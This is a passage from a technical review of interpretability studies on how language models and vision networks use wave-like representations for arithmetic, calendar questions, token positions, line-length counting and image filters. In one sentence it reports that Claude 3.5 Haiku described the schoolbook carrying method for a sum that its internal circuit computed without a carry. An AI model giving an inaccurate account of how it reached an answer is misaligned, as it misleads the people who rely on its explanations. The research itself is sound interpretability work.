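Zhou and colleagues then applied the output weights to the contributions of the attention heads and the neurons in each layer. For 15 + 93, some contributions raised the logits of all numbers near 108. Others raised the logits of every number with the same remainder as 108 when divided by a number such as 2 or 10. The neurons in layer 33 raised even numbers, and those in layer 45 raised numbers ending in 8. In a DFT over the possible answers, the first kind of contribution appears as slow waves and the second as fast waves, with periods around 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A slow wave has a broad peak, so it can't separate 108 from 107 or 109, but a wave of period 2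 can, because 107 and 109 are odd. The five strongest waves in the final logits were enough to give 108 the highest score.

To test whether the model needs both long-period and short-period waves, the researchers removed either those with periods longer than about 10 or the shorter ones. The unaltered model got 99.7% of sums right.

| Waves removed | From attention only | From neurons only | From both |
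|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

As expected, removing slow waves from the neurons often made the model miss by 10, 50 or 100 but keep the right last digit, and removing fast waves from attention made it miss by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the neurons mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly determines the remainder. But the neurons also compute remainders. Removing their fast waves hardly matters while attention still supplies them, but it lowers accuracy by another 51 percentage points once attention doesn't.

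The copy of GPT-2-XL trained from random weights on sums alone had no peaks at short periods in its logits. It approximated the answer and was often off by one.

The model in this experiment had extra training on sums, but GPT-J and Phi-2, two open models without that training, had peaks at the same short periods when the prompt included four worked examples. Zhou and colleagues also note that when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got sums wrong, their answers were always off by a multiple of 10. This is weak evidence for Fourier features, because a model that added digit by digit and got the tens digit wrong would make the same errors.

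### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without training them further. The models correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, respectively. They analyzed GPT-J, whose neurons are simpler than Llama's, in the most detail.

They modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted combination of nine quantities:

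a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A line and one circle make a helix, like a spiral staircase. With T = 10, each turn takes ten steps, and numbers with the same last digit lie directly above one another. With four circles the shape has too many dimensions to draw, but Kantamneni and Tegmark still call it a helix. They chose periods 2, 5 and 10 from peaks in the spectrum, and 100 partly because its signal was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The line fits only up to 99, because the values along GPT-J's strongest direction of variation jump at 100.

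*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* tested whether GPT-J uses this helix by running the model on one sum, replacing the activation at the first number with the helix's approximation of the activation for a different number, and measuring how much the logit of the new correct answer rose. The table gives the largest rise at any layer. For comparison, it also gives the rise when the replacement was the actual activation for the different number, an approximation using the nine directions in which activations vary most, or a curve built from nine powers of *a*.

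| Calculation | Actual activation | Helix | Circles without the line | Nine main directions | Powers of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix reproduced 86% of the full effect, and the circles alone reproduced 82%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result isn't just due to the formula's flexibility. Deleting the helix's directions hurt addition about as much as deleting the whole activation. For multiplication and division, however, the helix did worse than the nine main directions, so the activations must contain something else that those calculations use.

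Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token of the prompt.
2. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for a + b.
3. Neurons in layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

GPT-J uses only a small share of its attention heads and neurons for addition. Twenty of its 448 attention heads account for about 84% of the heads' total contribution, and with only 1% of its neurons working normally, the model still completed 80% of the prompts correctly. When the researchers replaced the inputs to those neurons with fitted linear and periodic functions of a, b and a + b, the model kept about three quarters of that performance. At some layers, the nine-part helix for a + b reproduced the effect of the last token's activation better than the activation's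 27 strongest directions did.

They conclude that all three models use the Clock algorithm, which adds numbers by adding angles. They have good evidence for how the process starts and ends, but they could not find how the neurons turn waves in a and waves in b into waves in a + b. They suspect that the neurons use the Clock's trigonometric identities, but the Pizza algorithm also starts from circles and ends with waves in a + b, so evidence about the start and end does not rule it out. They accept that the Clock may be one of several methods working together. The helix for a + b had less effect on the answer in Llama than in the other two models.

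It is also unclear why a model that stores numbers on a line would not simply add them along it. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the line is too noisy. In preliminary tests, GPT-J would have been considerably less accurate if it had relied on the line.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They concluded that the models do arithmetic using many neurons that each follow a simple rule, rather than a single algorithm. They call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

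In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token, where neurons from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to do this. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each of these neurons' activations for every pair of inputs and compared the plot with a list of rules. One neuron, for example, is active in subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, so it supports 158 as the answer to 226 − 68. Other rules concern remainders ("the first number is even"), digit patterns ("1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place") or equal inputs. A neuron matched a rule if the rule applied to at least 60% of the inputs that activated it most. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons matched some rule. The researchers wrote the rules after inspecting the neurons and tried many ranges and remainders for each, which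 makes the 91% figure less impressive.

Removing neurons is a better test. When the researchers removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on questions where that rule applied fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and accuracy on other questions fell by less. Most answers stayed correct because several rules supported each one. Removing the neurons for all the rules that applied to a question lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for other rules.

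Questions the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than questions it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But the neurons matching the questions it got wrong gave the correct answer less total support. In Pythia-6.9B, the rules developed gradually during training, and the researchers found no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), researchers at Anthropic described a similar mixture in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a "replacement model" to imitate the original's neurons with units that are easier to interpret, then drew a graph of how those units influence one another on a particular prompt. For 36 + 59, the graph has two paths. One combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in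 5. Together they give 95. Neither path carries a 1, although Claude described the schoolbook method, including the carry, when the researchers asked how it had got the answer.

The unit for "6 plus 9" is also active outside explicit sums. It helps predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995, which requires adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced it with the unit for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, so the unit controls the last digit.

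### Working 36 + 59 both ways

On the helix, each number has an angle on every circle, and adding the angles gives the position of the sum.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Sums at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

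On the circle of period 100, 94 and 96 are very close to 95, but the circles with shorter periods rule them out. The number 195 falls at the same point as 95 on the period-100 circle, and the linear component rules it out.

The heuristics are that an even number plus an odd number is odd, that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5, and that the sum is between 90 and 100. Only 95 satisfies all three. Claude's estimate of "near 92" also leads to 95 when combined with the last digit, because 95 is three away and the next nearest number ending in 5, 85, is seven away.

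These descriptions mostly agree, and they all separate rough size from remainder, as Zhou and colleagues did. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the totals that neurons receive, while Nikankin and colleagues classified the activations that neurons produce from those totals. A neuron can turn a wave into a rule such as "the sum ends in 5". Suppose its input is cos(2π(n − 5)/10), where n is the sum, and it is active only when that input exceeds 0.9. The input is 1 if n ends in 5 and at most 0.81 otherwise, so the neuron is active only for sums that end in 5.

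Researchers still disagree about how models compute the last digit of a sum. A model could use rotation, a single procedure that works for every pair of digits, or a lookup table with a separate entry for each pair. If it uses a table, disabling the entry for 6 and 9 should spoil only sums with those last digits, whereas if it rotates, disturbing the period-10 circle should spoil sums of all kinds. The *Polymer* experiment favours a table in Claude, but it doesn't show what activates the entry, which could read the digits from circles in earlier layers. The helix results come from other models, so both accounts could be right.

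### Six months after August

Nikankin and colleagues studied explicit arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues asked whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the same mechanisms for questions without numerals, such as "What month is six months after August?" They also tested weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and ordinary sums.

The model's mistakes suggested that it doesn't add months by rotating around a circle. It was right every time when the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only 55% of the time when the count passed December. Rotation would make four months after November no harder to compute than four months after January. The pattern was similar for weekdays, where accuracy fell from 95% to 65% when the count passed the end of the cycle, and for hours, where it fell from 100% to 61%.

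To find where the calculation happens, Feucht and colleagues searched the activations at the last token for a few directions, at most 16 of 4,096, that carry one part of the question. Copying the values along the starting-month directions from a question about October into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December". Just before the neurons of layer 18 act, such copying worked 93% of the time for the starting month and 98% for the number of months to add. Just after they act, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 points lower, but copying the answer worked 85% of the time, so these neurons had combined the two inputs. The pattern was similar for weekdays and hours. The circle of answers became readable at the last token only around layers 22 to 25.

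#### Exchanging months and numbers

If layer 18 represents "six months after August" as 14 (8 + 6), copying its activity into a plain sum should make the model answer 14. When the researchers copied such activity into prompts of the form "a + b =", the model gave the predicted number or that number plus 100 in more than 60% of cases, and it never named a month. The extra 100 is consistent with a calculation on circles, which can't distinguish 14 from 114 if the circles' periods divide 100. Counts of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced 3 and 15 in the sum, so the model had not yet reduced the count modulo 12.

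When the model named the wrong month, copying its activity into a sum still revealed the correct total 63% of the time. For example, when asked which month comes twenty months after October, the model could reach 30 but fail to convert it to June.

Copying in the other direction, from a sum to a calendar question, produced the predicted month, weekday or hour at least 40% of the time. For months, the rate roughly matched the model's normal accuracy.

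#### Steering the circles

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary sums to read waves of periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same probes found circles in the calendar questions. The researchers then moved the activity on those circles to the position of a different total. For four months after March, they might replace 7 with 6, which should change the answer from July to June. For a target total n, they set the coordinates on the circle of period T to

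10r · (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)),

where r is the circle's normal radius for that prompt.

On average, this moved probability to the intended answer in all four tasks, but results varied between prompts. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" and largely failed on "three months after January". The experiment shows that these directions affect the answer, but the factor of 10 takes the activity far outside its normal range. The copying experiments are better evidence of what the model ordinarily does because they use activity from real prompts.

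#### Twenty-eight neurons

Most of layer 18's contribution to the answer comes from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. Feucht and colleagues chose them because their output goes mostly into the directions that encode the answer to a sum. In the table, "only the 28" means the researchers switched off every other neuron in layer 18 but left the other layers unchanged. The calendar questions involve counting forward by at most one full cycle.

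| Task | Normal | Only the 28 | Without the 28 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

Without the 28 neurons, the model is still more accurate than guessing, so other parts of it can help compute sums. The list of 28 is probably also incomplete. When only those neurons were active, the additional errors in plain sums came mostly from pairs of large numbers, which suggests that the researchers missed some neurons with long periods.

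The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group's activity rises and falls with its period and feeds the circle of the same period. When the model calculates the time four hours after 18:00, the outputs of the period-5 neurons add up to an arrow that points to 22 mod 5 on their circle, and the other groups do the same on theirs. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons that distinguish odd from even, probability moved from the right answer to the numbers on either side.

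These neurons may also perform part of the computation that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. Each neuron in Llama computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the results. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons have one sum that depends mainly on the starting hour and another that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. They therefore multiply a function of a by a function of b, which the Clock algorithm requires and a weighted sum can't do. In plain addition, however, both factors depend on both numbers in all 28 neurons. Feucht and colleagues did not show that the products match the identities the Clock algorithm uses.

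The account fits weekdays least well. Copying between weekdays and sums worked best when Monday counted as 5, but steering worked best when Saturday counted as 0. Feucht and colleagues could not explain the numbering, though removing the 28 neurons clearly damaged the weekday answers. They also did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February. They tested only one model and only questions that count forward.

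### Models that write one digit at a time

All these experiments on open models used answers that fit in a single token. Juan and colleagues tested Gemma 4 12B, which writes 52 as two tokens, 5 and 2, and found that the most wave-like directions accounted for much less of the effect on its answers than they did in Llama 3.1 8B.

Just before Gemma starts to write the answer, 22 directions carry most of the information about it. Swapping them between two sums produced the other sum's complete answer 69 to 86% of the time. Nine of these directions determine the digit the model writes next. The other 13 still identify the whole number, but changing them hardly affects that digit and instead affects the one after it. When the researchers swapped those 13 directions between two numbers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, the model kept the first digit and then wrote the other number's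 second digit in 77.6% of cases.

Gemma therefore computes more of the answer than its next token requires, but the study doesn't explain how it adds. The difference from Llama could come from the tokenizer. Llama selects from a thousand number tokens at once, which requires separating close neighbours, while Gemma selects from ten digits. The two models also differ in many other ways, so a fair test of this explanation would vary only the tokenizer.

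### Building the circles in

*FoNE* (2025), by the four researchers behind the GPT-2-XL study and a fifth colleague, supplies the circles to test more directly whether they help. It gives every number a single token and computes its embedding from a formula, using one sine and one cosine per digit, with periods 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The number 36 sits at 216 degrees on the first circle and 129.6 degrees on the second, and the network doesn't have to learn either position.

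On six-digit decimal addition, a network with these embeddings reached 99% accuracy with 1/64 as much training data as networks that split numbers into digits or longer pieces. It also got every answer right in large tests of addition, subtraction and multiplication. The other networks had to assemble each number from several tokens, so some of the gain may come from using a single token per number. But a single token does not by itself produce readable remainders, since probes found almost none in the embeddings that Fu and colleagues' networks learned from sums up to 999, where every number had its own token.

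## Positions in a text

Attention compares tokens by their content, so a transformer also needs information about their order. Designers have often encoded this order with sines and cosines, much as *FoNE* encodes numbers. Other models learn their position vectors during training, and some of these vectors have become periodic too.

### Codes that designers chose

Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer in 2017, gave each position i a fixed vector of d numbers and added it to the token's embedding. Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, give the formula as

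PE(i, 2j) = sin(i / 10000^(2j/d))

PE(i, 2j + 1) = cos(i / 10000^(2j/d)).

Each pair j puts the position on a circle. A full turn takes about 6.3 tokens on the fastest circle and almost 63,000 on the slowest.

Moving k tokens along the text rotates each pair by the same angle from any starting position. A weighted sum can perform that rotation, so the designers expected networks to easily learn to attend to, for example, the token three places back. They also tried learned position vectors and got nearly identical results, according to the passage of their paper quoted in *Survey on Positional Encoding*.

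Many current models use rotary encoding, which Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can attend to, and their dot product determines how much attention the head gives that token. Rotary encoding splits both vectors into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The effect on the dot product depends only on the distance between the two tokens. In the standard version, the fastest pair rotates by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian.

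The designers set these frequencies, but training determines how much the model uses each one. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) measured the average length of each pair in the queries and keys of Gemma 7B. This length limits how much a pair can affect attention. The slowest pairs were much longer than the rest. The value vectors, which carry the content that attention passes on and are not rotated, showed no such pattern. Barbero and colleagues suspect that the model uses the slow pairs to match tokens by meaning, because these pairs hardly turn over ordinary distances.

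A few heads instead relied on the fastest pairs and attended to the current or previous token, regardless of the words. Barbero and colleagues proved that a head with no position encoding can't do this, because it can't distinguish repeated copies of a token. With rotary encoding, a head can make the query match the key exactly when they are one token apart. As the distance changes from one token, the fast pairs reduce the match most quickly.

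They also trained two-billion-parameter models without rotating the quarter of the pairs that normally turn slowest. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 4.46 to 4.44 on one dataset and stayed the same on another. The slowest rotations therefore seem unnecessary, but leaving the fastest quarter unrotated instead also made little difference. *LeRoPE* (2026) adjusted the frequencies during training, using one extra number per pair, and did better than fixed frequencies in models from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters.

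### Position vectors that models learn

GPT-2 has a separate vector for each of 1,024 positions. These vectors start out random and are learned in training. In the smallest trained model they form a helix, and three of the 768 dimensions account for about 90% of their variance. Five models of the same family that Stanford researchers trained have similar helices, but the shape is much less clear in GPT-2-XL.

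In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2024) looked beyond the input vectors and averaged GPT-2's activations at each position over 6,400 passages, which leaves only what depends on position. The averages occupied about 11 dimensions in a typical layer. Song and Zhong then applied a cosine version of the DFT to a table of the similarities between every two positions. The three lowest frequencies accounted for 95.4% of the table's strength and the ten lowest for 99.7%.

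GPT-2's learned position code differs from the one designed in 2017, which spreads over more dimensions and has less of its strength at low frequencies. The 2017 code also gives each position a sharp peak of similarity with itself, whereas GPT-2's similarities change smoothly. Song and Zhong proved that a few slow waves can reproduce any sufficiently smooth table of similarities, so slow waves alone are weak evidence that a model computes with angles. The smoothness also depends on the training data. In a small transformer trained on written-out sums, the ten lowest frequencies explained only about half of the similarity table.

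Not all language models learn a periodic code. In *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, Luo and Love (2025) compared learned position vectors in several model families, including Meta's OPT and Galactica, which Meta trained on scientific text. Wang and Chen had earlier compared GPT-2 with BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in missing words.

| Model | Similarity between position vectors as distance grows |
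|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | Falls and rises periodically |
| OPT 350M | Falls and rises periodically |
| OPT 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B and 6.7B | No such periodic pattern |
| Galactica 125M and 1.3B | Periodic |
| Galactica 6.7B | Closer to a simple decrease |
| GPT-2 design trained on neuroscience articles | Weak decrease, dips below zero, then returns to zero |
| BERT and RoBERTa | High only for nearby positions |

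Wang and Chen suggest that BERT and RoBERTa need only local positions because they can use words on both sides of a gap. The OPT results are harder to explain, since neither size nor training data distinguishes the 350M model from the other OPT models. A similarity that falls without rising again can still be a sum of many waves, so these models may lack only a dominant frequency. Either way, a language model can evidently work without a helix. Luo and Love leave open whether GPT-2's oscillations are useful or an artefact of training.

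There is some evidence that attention heads use the wave-like components of learned position vectors. Yamamoto and Matsuzaki (2023), in *Absolute Position Embedding Learns Sinusoid-like Waves for Attention Based on Relative Position*, found that these components pass into the queries and keys, where some heads shift the phases of these components so that attention concentrates on nearby tokens.

The smallest GPT-2 model can work without its exact position vectors. Researchers averaged these vectors over groups of ten consecutive positions, so that all ten tokens in a group received the same vector. The model could still copy "apple orange" in the right order with over 99% confidence, and the main heads that attend to the previous token behaved almost as before. Performance began to break down only with groups of 50 to 100.

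The heads also had position signals built by GPT-2's early layers, which use the fact that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. These signals form a different helix from the one in the input. Averaging them in groups of ten just before the third layer badly disrupted a previous-token head in that layer. That head gives higher scores to later positions but a low score to the current token, which leaves the previous token with the highest score. A more precise head two layers later was barely affected, because it mostly combines the results of earlier heads. GPT-2 seems to use a helix to find the previous token, but not mainly the one in its input.

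### Counting characters in a line

A language model must work out some positions itself because its input does not include them. To predict where lines end in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and scanned articles, it must count the characters since the last line break, although its tokens vary in length and carry no character counts. It must also infer the width from earlier lines and check whether the next word fits.

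Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They rewrapped prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks with high probability. In their main example, the width is 50 characters and the current line has 42, leaving eight. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the line should break.

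#### A curve in six dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which formed a curve. The curve resembled a helix in the first three dimensions and had a more complicated twist in the other three. As with years, a linear probe could still recover the count from the curve, explaining 98.5% of its variance.

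Several attention heads produce the curve by adding their outputs, each of which lies almost on a straight line. Each head in the first layer covers a different stretch of the line of text. It estimates the character count from the number of tokens, at about four characters each, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the second layer make the estimate more precise.

#### Sensing the end of the line

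At line-break tokens, the model stores the width of earlier lines on a second curve. "Boundary heads" compare the two curves. Their weights rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count aligns with a slightly larger width. The dot product is then greatest when the line is nearly full, and the same weights work for every width.

One boundary head isn't enough to determine how many characters remain, because its output can be similar at two different distances from the end. For example, the first head Gurnee and colleagues examined could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. The model uses three heads in the same layer with different offsets, and their combined output places the number of remaining characters on a curve in two dimensions.

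Late in the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary scored 0.91 at identifying line ends, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

#### Changing the count

Deleting the six-dimensional character count from an early layer greatly increased the model's error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on other tokens. In the "aluminum" example, Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Doing this in only those six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line, and a similar replacement of the remaining-characters signal had the same effect.

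They also predicted a way to mislead the model. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a section in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the example, without changing the line's length, drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive pairs were mostly ones used in code, and many of these also drew the counting heads' attention away from the line break.

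### Why the curve ripples

To place line breaks correctly, a model has to distinguish neighbouring counts. If 150 counts lay along a line with enough space between them, the largest would need very long vectors, but transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard length. Giving each count its own dimension would avoid this but use 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions can keep neighbouring counts distinguishable without needing such long vectors or so many dimensions.

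Gurnee and colleagues explain the ripples with a simplified case in which the counts form a ring. Ideally, each count would resemble its near neighbours and be unrelated to all the others. The table of these similarities is circulant, so its eigenvectors are waves. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps a constant and the waves of frequencies 1 and 2. If the ideal similarity has a very narrow peak, these are almost equally strong, and the similarity of two counts d apart becomes approximately

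(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5, where θ = 2πd/150.

| Distance d | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The similarity falls below zero and then rises again, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. This happens because the remaining waves can't cancel everywhere outside the peak without the discarded fast ones. The frequency-2 wave also bends the circle into a rippled loop, as it does for the months. Claude's count vectors show the same kind of ringing.

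The extra waves also move neighbouring counts farther apart. Three equally strong circles of frequencies 1, 2 and 3 occupy six dimensions. They put neighbouring counts about 2.2 times as far apart as a single circle does when the vectors have the same length.

Ripples can arise without any Fourier calculation. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve with similar ringing.

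### Counting curves in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study on publicly available models, using lines of 150 characters.

| Model | Variance in count explained by a linear probe | Variation among average activations in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 87% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 97.1% |
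| Pythia-410m | 72% | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 36% | 78.8% |

GPT-2 also predicted line breaks poorly. GPT-2-XL got 19.7% right, compared with 63.8% for the much smaller Pythia-410m, so T-Tech attributes the difference mainly to training data. The curves in Llama, Qwen and Gemma would take about 155 characters to complete a turn, slightly more than a whole line. This is weak evidence for a periodic code. Most of the variation in these curves is in three dimensions, so they have fewer dimensions to ripple in than Claude's.

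T-Tech only measured activations, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) also altered them in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. Deleting the three main count directions in Llama 3.1 8B sharply increased its line-break errors, while deleting three random directions had almost no effect. They then trained small additions to the model's weights, either to predict line breaks or, with no reward for correct breaks, to bring the count activations closer to an ideal helix.

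| Version of the model | Average error in characters | Fit to the ideal helix |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained to predict line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained only to match the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Training on the helix alone therefore helped considerably. But when Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix coordinates from either trained model into the original, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the benefit must come from changes outside those three directions. The model that placed breaks best had only a slightly cleaner helix than the original, so a clean helix is a poor guide to accuracy.

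The closest match to Claude comes from a larger model and a different task. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words and found three attention heads whose combined output grows as the end approaches. The same heads track the length of random strings when earlier strings in the prompt all have the same length. The model represents the target length and the current position on two curves. These curves are mostly aligned where position equals length, and their similarities show ringing. Replacing the activations at the ends of the earlier strings changed the length the model predicted for the next one. The heads are also active near the ends of DNA sequences, tweets and table cells.

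In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari (2026) tracked how a counting curve formed in a small transformer trained on synthetic text with one fixed line width. The curve emerged fairly abruptly, just as the network began to predict line breaks accurately. Deleting the count directions had no effect early in training, but did more and more damage as the curve took shape. During this transition, the attention weights changed along only a few directions, and smaller initial weights delayed it. Both findings resemble the theories of modular addition in which features grow one at a time from small weights.

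### Shifting or packing

One explanation for these curves is that models need to compare positions in the same way everywhere in a line or a text. Waves allow this, as in the 2017 code, because a single matrix can rotate each circle by the required angle and so slide the whole curve along itself, as the boundary heads do. If the counts lay on a straight line, the product of a query and a key would keep growing with both counts instead of peaking where they match.

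A model can meet this requirement without using waves. For a given shift s, a single matrix can turn (1, n, n²) into (1, n + s, (n + s)²) for every n, but the magnitude of these vectors grows quickly with n. Over an unlimited range, only constants and sums of sines and cosines allow such shifts while keeping the vectors bounded.

The other explanation is packing, the need to fit many distinguishable values into a few dimensions. It accounts for why the model uses several frequencies, which shifting does not, since one circle could already be shifted. It also fits two details in Claude. The ringing becomes stronger over the first few layers as the count becomes more precise, and the number of remaining characters, which has a much smaller range, needs only two dimensions.

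But packing doesn't explain why the ripples are so regular. Gurnee and colleagues point out that no matrix can slide a typical tightly packed curve, such as those in their simulation, along itself. A matrix can do this to Claude's curve, and waves explain at most 10% less of the curve's variance than the best set of the same number of directions. The waves don't fit exactly, because the model represents large counts less precisely than small ones. The co-occurrence theory of months and years also predicts rippled curves, but it doesn't apply directly to character counts, which are not words in the text.

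The most plausible account of Claude's curve combines the two explanations. Shifting is a reason to use waves, and packing is a reason to use more than one. This account is less convincing for GPT-2's input vectors, because coarsening them does little harm and most OPT models work without a periodic pattern. A network that needs a precise count but never compares it with a second one would help separate the explanations. Packing predicts ripples there too, but gives no reason to expect that a matrix could slide the curve along itself. Chaudhari's network is close to this case because its line width never changes, but an ordered curve is compatible with both explanations.

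## Image filters and invariance in vision networks

Networks that classify images usually learn small striped patterns of weights in their first layer. Each pattern is a filter, a grid of weights that the network lays over part of an image. It multiplies each pixel by the weight at the same place and adds up the products. Many of these patterns resemble Gabor filters, in which a wave fades out away from the centre. *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) gives the formula

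G(x, y) = A · exp(−(x² + y²)/(2σ²)) · cos((2π/λ)(x cos θ + y sin θ) − φ).

The cosine is a wave with period λ, direction θ and phase φ. The exponential is a bell-shaped window of width σ, and A sets the overall strength. One filter in that study has a period of 5.66 pixels and a window width of 2.2 pixels. If the weight at its centre is 1, the weight half a period away is −0.44, and a full period away it is 0.04. The filter therefore has one bright stripe between two dark ones and almost nothing beyond them.

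A sine wave that covers the whole image measures how much of one frequency the image contains, but not where. A Gabor filter measures a range of frequencies in one place. The response of the filter above is at least half its maximum from about 0.09 to 0.26 cycles per pixel, a range of 1.5 octaves (doublings of frequency). A narrower window would widen this range.

If an image is black except for one bright pixel, a filter's output is proportional to its weight at that pixel. The output of a full-wave filter is therefore a Fourier feature of the pixel's position, while the output of a Gabor filter behaves like one only inside the filter's window.

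### From the visual cortex to image classifiers

In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered cells in the visual cortex, now called simple cells, that respond to edges and bars at a particular angle. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), Marcelja (1980) and Daugman (1985) showed that Gabor functions describe these cells' responses well. Field (1987) related the cells' behaviour to the statistics of natural scenes.

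In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, produced similar filters from photographs alone. They described each image patch I as a weighted sum of learned patterns, with coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on, and minimised

(squared error in rebuilding I) + β Σ S(aᵢ/s),

where β and s are constants. The second term penalises descriptions that use many patterns at once. One choice for S(x) was log(1 + x²). With s = 1, two coefficients of 1 then cost 1.39, while a single coefficient of √2, which has the same total squared size, costs 1.10. This approach is called sparse coding.

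The training images were 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American Northwest. Almost all of the 192 learned patterns were local stripes at a particular angle. They covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency on average and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 1.5 octaves and a ratio of 2 for simple cells. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* cites Ringach's finding of important differences between simple cells in macaques and filters learned by a closely related method.

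Image classifiers learn similar filters without being trained to use few patterns. The first-layer filters of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition competition, were mostly stripes at various angles and coloured blobs. Marchetti and colleagues list later networks with Gabor-like filters, including some trained to predict video rather than name objects.

In some newer networks, each filter acts on only one of a layer's many channels. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) builds on a study of millions of such filters from all layers. The filters fell into a few classes that resembled bell-shaped Gaussian curves and their derivatives, and eight filters could replace them all without a major loss of performance. The second derivative of a Gaussian has a central stripe with a stripe of the opposite sign on either side, much like the Gabor filter above, but there is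 little reason to call filters with so few stripes waves.

### Why sparse codes are local

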